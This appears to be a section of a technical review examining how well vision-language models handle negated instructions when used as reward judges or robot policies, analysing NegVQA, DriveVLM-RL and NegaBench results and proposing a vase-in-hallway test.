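A simple calculation helps to separate misunderstanding the question from misunderstanding the image. Let $p$ be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and suppose that it takes account of the "not" in a share $q$ of the negated ones. In the rest it answers as if the "not" were missing, so it is right only when it would have got the original question wrong. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

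$$a=q\,p+(1-q)(1-p)$$

and solving for $q$ gives the last column for five of the models:

| Model | Original questions (%) | Negated questions (%) | Implied share $q$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7 | 32.2 | 21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8 | 57.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5 | 74.5 | 83 |

The shares are rough, since a model can also fail in other ways, but they suggest that the small models usually ignored the "not" and the largest usually didn't. LLaVA did worse than guessing on *NegVQA* despite its good results on NegBench. NegBench puts the negation in the answers, which the model can check against the picture one by one, while *NegVQA* puts it in the question.

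Zhang and colleagues report "a hint of" a U-shaped trend, in which accuracy on negated questions first falls and then rises as models grow. They attribute the fall to better vision, because a model that ignores "not" scores lower the better it answers the original question. In their account, accuracy recovers only when the model is large enough to handle the negation as well. This is consistent with the formula, in which $a$ falls as $p$ rises whenever $q$ is below one half.

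But this can't explain the clearest dip in their results. In the Cambrian family, accuracy on negated questions fell from 55.7% at 8 billion parameters to 50.3% at 13 billion, then rose to 59.9% at 34 billion. Both smaller models scored about 84% on the original questions, so the 13-billion model must have handled "not" worse. In the Qwen2-VL family, accuracy rose with every increase in size. Training also seems to matter a lot, since two Molmo models with 7 billion parameters scored 38.6% and 55.3%.

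The evidence for the U shape is therefore thin, but the high scores of the largest models fit the optimistic view fairly well. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models available at the end of 2026. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models more on negation, because only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

The effect of such an accuracy on a reward is harder to judge. Suppose a generative judge gives a reward of 1 to frames that satisfy "the robot has not knocked over the vase" and 0 to all others. It recognises a fallen vase perfectly but takes account of the "not" 59% of the time. If the errors occur at random from frame to frame, a frame with an upright vase receives 0.59 on average and one with a fallen vase receives 0.41, so training would still favour keeping the vase upright.

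If the errors instead depend on the wording, a judge that misreads this sentence once would misread it in every frame, because the prompt stays the same throughout training. The robot would then earn reward for breaking the vase. *NegVQA* can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't repeat one negated question over many frames of the same scene.

### Replacing CLIP in a safety experiment

Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with a generative model's judgement by replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B in their racing experiment. In that experiment, a danger score helps set the collision penalty, and a safe-driving score adds a bonus to the reward. For each frame, they asked the model whether the image showed "safe driving conditions" and whether it showed "driving danger or imminent collision", and used the probability of "yes" as each score.

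Over three training runs with Qwen, the cars averaged 45.5 steps in contact with obstacles, compared with 30.5 with CLIP and a limit of 25. The individual runs averaged 24.9, 34.0 and 77.7 steps, so a single bad run accounts for the difference, which isn't statistically significant. The return fell from 48.4 to 8.2, much more than chance would explain. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the vision-language model's capacity isn't what limits safety.

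The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. As described earlier, the danger score barely affects the penalty. Qwen's average danger score stayed between 0.60 and 0.64, about the same as CLIP's, so the swap left even this small effect almost unchanged. The drop in return probably doesn't mean that the cars drove worse either, because in the CLIP version nearly all of the return came from the bonus. The program multiplies the bonus by a confidence factor, which for Qwen is

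$$\kappa=\left|\frac{2r}{r+c}-1\right|$$

where $r$ is the score for safe driving and $c$ the score for danger. If the two scores are close together, $\kappa$ is near zero and the bonus almost vanishes. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they didn't retune the confidence setting for the new model and that this could explain the lower return.

Both questions were also affirmative, so the experiment doesn't test negation. The generative judge was much slower than CLIP, taking 113 milliseconds to score one frame compared with about 7. At that speed, scoring every frame of a million-step training run would take 31 hours. Tetteh and Fleming therefore scored only every eighth frame, or about three per second of simulated time, so a brief contact can begin and end between two scored frames.

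### Letting a generative model choose the sentence

A generative model can also supply only the sentence, while CLIP does the scoring. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adds this to *VLM-RL*, whose fixed goals mention only accidents between cars. A fast object detector checks the camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and various animals. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL-4B receives three recent frames and selects one of ten descriptions, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then scores the camera image with *VLM-RL*'s formula, using the selected description in place of the fixed negative goal. The program adds the result to *VLM-RL*'s own score.

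This suits both models, because the generative model uses several frames and can tell a crossing pedestrian from one standing still, and nine of the ten descriptions CLIP scores are purely affirmative. The exception is "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles", which the system uses when the detected objects are far away. The program subtracts the score for this sentence too. Since the positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents", the two scores should nearly cancel, leaving the reward for a clear road about the same as if the generative model had not run.

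In tests on ten routes with cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, the system succeeded on 57% of trips, compared with 40% for *VLM-RL* retrained in the same traffic. Its average speed at impact was 1.8 km/h, compared with 10.1 km/h for *VLM-RL*. It had 0.20 collisions per trip and *VLM-RL* had 0.10, but both figures vary too much between training runs to show which system collides less.

Those cars also lost many points for every collision. Huang and colleagues removed that penalty in a separate experiment, in which hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no direct effect on the reward and didn't end the episode. This is a closer test of whether descriptions alone can enforce "do not hit anyone". During training, the cars hit an average of 476 such road users, compared with 608 for *VLM-RL*. At the end of training, 27% of recent episodes still included at least one such collision,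 compared with 34% for *VLM-RL*.

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that their reward provides enough guidance without a penalty. A reduction of about a fifth is useful if it holds up, but the total varied widely across only three training runs. The car also still hit somebody in one episode out of four, so it wasn't obeying a prohibition.

Success was 43% with a generative model of 2 billion parameters, 57% with 4 billion and 60% with 8 billion. The smallest and largest versions had one training run each, and the three runs of the middle version had a standard deviation of 15 points, so these differences could be due to chance. Size may matter little anyway, because the model only has to choose from a list.

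The car drove worse when the generative model was used on every frame, with a success rate of 30% in a single run. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable descriptions of harmless scenes, such as a warning on an empty road that a vehicle might appear. They also say that rewards arrived too late when the model had more frames to process.

For the hallway, a similar system could have a generative model choose between "a vase standing upright" and "a vase lying on its side". The program could then apply a fixed penalty if the model chooses the second. Passing the chosen sentence to CLIP instead replaces a clear decision with a small difference in similarity. The one advantage of using CLIP is that a wrong description should match the picture poorly and so lead to a smaller penalty.

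The engineers still have to list the risks, and the generative model never receives a prohibition. *DriveVLM-RL* therefore shows a way to avoid negation, much like subtracting a fixed negative goal, but leaves open whether the generative model would handle "not" correctly.

### Robots that receive the instruction directly

Vision-language-action models show the largest improvement on negated instructions. Li and colleagues built NegaBench, ten simulated tasks with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A run counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without violating the exclusion. The model $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, succeeded in 92.77% of runs with affirmative instructions and 2.60% of runs with negated ones.

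A success rate of 2.60% is much lower than expected from a robot that ignored the exclusion. A robot picking at random from three foods, for example, would avoid the chips two times out of three. Since the robot could carry out the movements, the most likely explanation is that it usually went for the item named after "except". This is stronger evidence of reversal than any of the tests on reward models. But the reversal may be specific to these robots, because nearly all their training taught them to act on the objects named in the instruction.

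Li and colleagues corrected this without collecting new demonstrations. They paired each negated instruction with affirmative instructions that satisfy it, such as placing the hamburger on the plate, and with the one it rules out. They then added small layers to the model and trained only those. Training made the model's internal representations of the negated instruction and the relevant parts of the image resemble those that an unmodified copy produced for an affirmative instruction that satisfied it.

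Success on negated instructions rose to 88.45%, while success on affirmative ones stayed at 92.51%. Full training on demonstrations of negated instructions reached 88.60% but took 180 hours instead of 4.6. On a real robot arm with five household tasks, success on negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. Two other models gained less in simulation, reaching 57.75% and 63.30%.

Changing the representation of the words without the training on image representations gave only 21.35% success on negated instructions. Li and colleagues also found that the instruction influenced the robot's actions mainly by changing how the model represented the image. When they prevented the image representation from using the text, the actions for acceptable and excluded instructions became almost identical.

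CLIP embeds the image without using the sentence, whereas a generative judge can draw on the image patches relevant to the question before it answers. This is a reason to expect the judge to do better with a sentence such as "without knocking over the vase", which requires attention to the state of one particular object.

They also tried a simpler method, in which Qwen3-VL-2B looks at the scene and rewrites every instruction as an affirmative command before $\pi_{0.5}$ receives it. Success on negated instructions was 55.70%, far better than without rewriting but well below the trained model. The results by type of exclusion, in percent, help to explain why:

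| What the instruction excludes | Affirmative, not rewritten | Affirmative, rewritten | Negated, rewritten | Negated, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 91.6 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| An attribute | 88.0 | 84.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| One side of a comparison | 89.0 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 78.0 |
| A goal or location | 96.0 | 93.5 | 60.5 | 93.5 |
| Several things at once | 99.3 | 73.9 | 46.5 | 98.8 |

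For objects, rewriting did about as badly with affirmative instructions, which needed no rewriting, as with negated ones. The small model must have spoiled many instructions that were already fine, so negation was not the main difficulty with objects. It seems to have caused trouble with comparisons, locations and combinations, however. Li and colleagues conclude that rewriting is not an effective solution in this setting. Their result is fair evidence against rewriting with a 2-billion-parameter model, but a larger model might do much better, and a program could leave affirmative instructions unchanged.

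Rewriting an instruction is also easier for a reward than for a robot. Li and colleagues' system had to rewrite the instruction every time it requested new actions, which slowed the robot. A reward prompt needs rewriting only once, before training starts, so a designer could use the best model available and check the result. "Go to the door without knocking over the vase" might become the positive goal "a robot at the door" and the negative goal "a vase lying on its side". CLIP would still have to distinguish a fallen vase from an upright one.

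None of this tests a reward. NegaBench measures whether a robot carries out an instruction, and its training method uses no reward model. The method also adapts a robot to a given set of negated instructions, so 88.45% does not measure success on prohibitions the robot has never seen. Most of these exclusions concern which object to take or where to put it, so a robot can satisfy them by choosing a different object or place. The owner of the vase, however, wants the robot to avoid an accident while doing another task.

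### A test for a generative judge

To find out whether a generative judge can enforce a prohibition, researchers would have to train agents on its answers. They could use a simulated hallway that records every fall of the vase and show the judge a video of each complete run. Three groups of agents would earn 1 point for a run that reaches the door with the vase unharmed and 0 for any other run, but the program would determine this differently for each group:

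- It asks one question with a negation: "Did the robot reach the door without knocking over the vase?"
- It asks two affirmative questions, "Did the robot reach the door?" and "Did the robot knock over the vase?", and gives the point only if the answers are yes and no.
- It takes both facts from the simulator.

If the agents trained on the negated question break the vase more often than those trained on two affirmative questions, the judge handles the negated wording poorly. If both groups break it more often than the agents trained on the simulator's record, the judge also misses some of the falls. Equal results in all three groups would support the optimistic view, at least for this prohibition. Telling a 5% rate of broken vases from a 10% rate would take roughly 430 test runs per group, spread over several training runs because training outcomes vary. Scoring each complete run would take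 only one or two calls to the judge, but the agents would learn more slowly than from a score for every frame.

The researchers could run an easier check before any training. For the same video, a judge's probabilities of "yes" to "Has the vase fallen over?" and "Has the vase not fallen over?" should add up to about 1. If the judge gives 0.9 and 0.8, it is treating the two questions as nearly the same. The check needs no labels, so the researchers could run it on many prohibitions and wordings, and repeat it during training on the agents' own runs. They would still need the simulator's record to find falls that the judge misses under both questions, for example because the robot blocks the camera.
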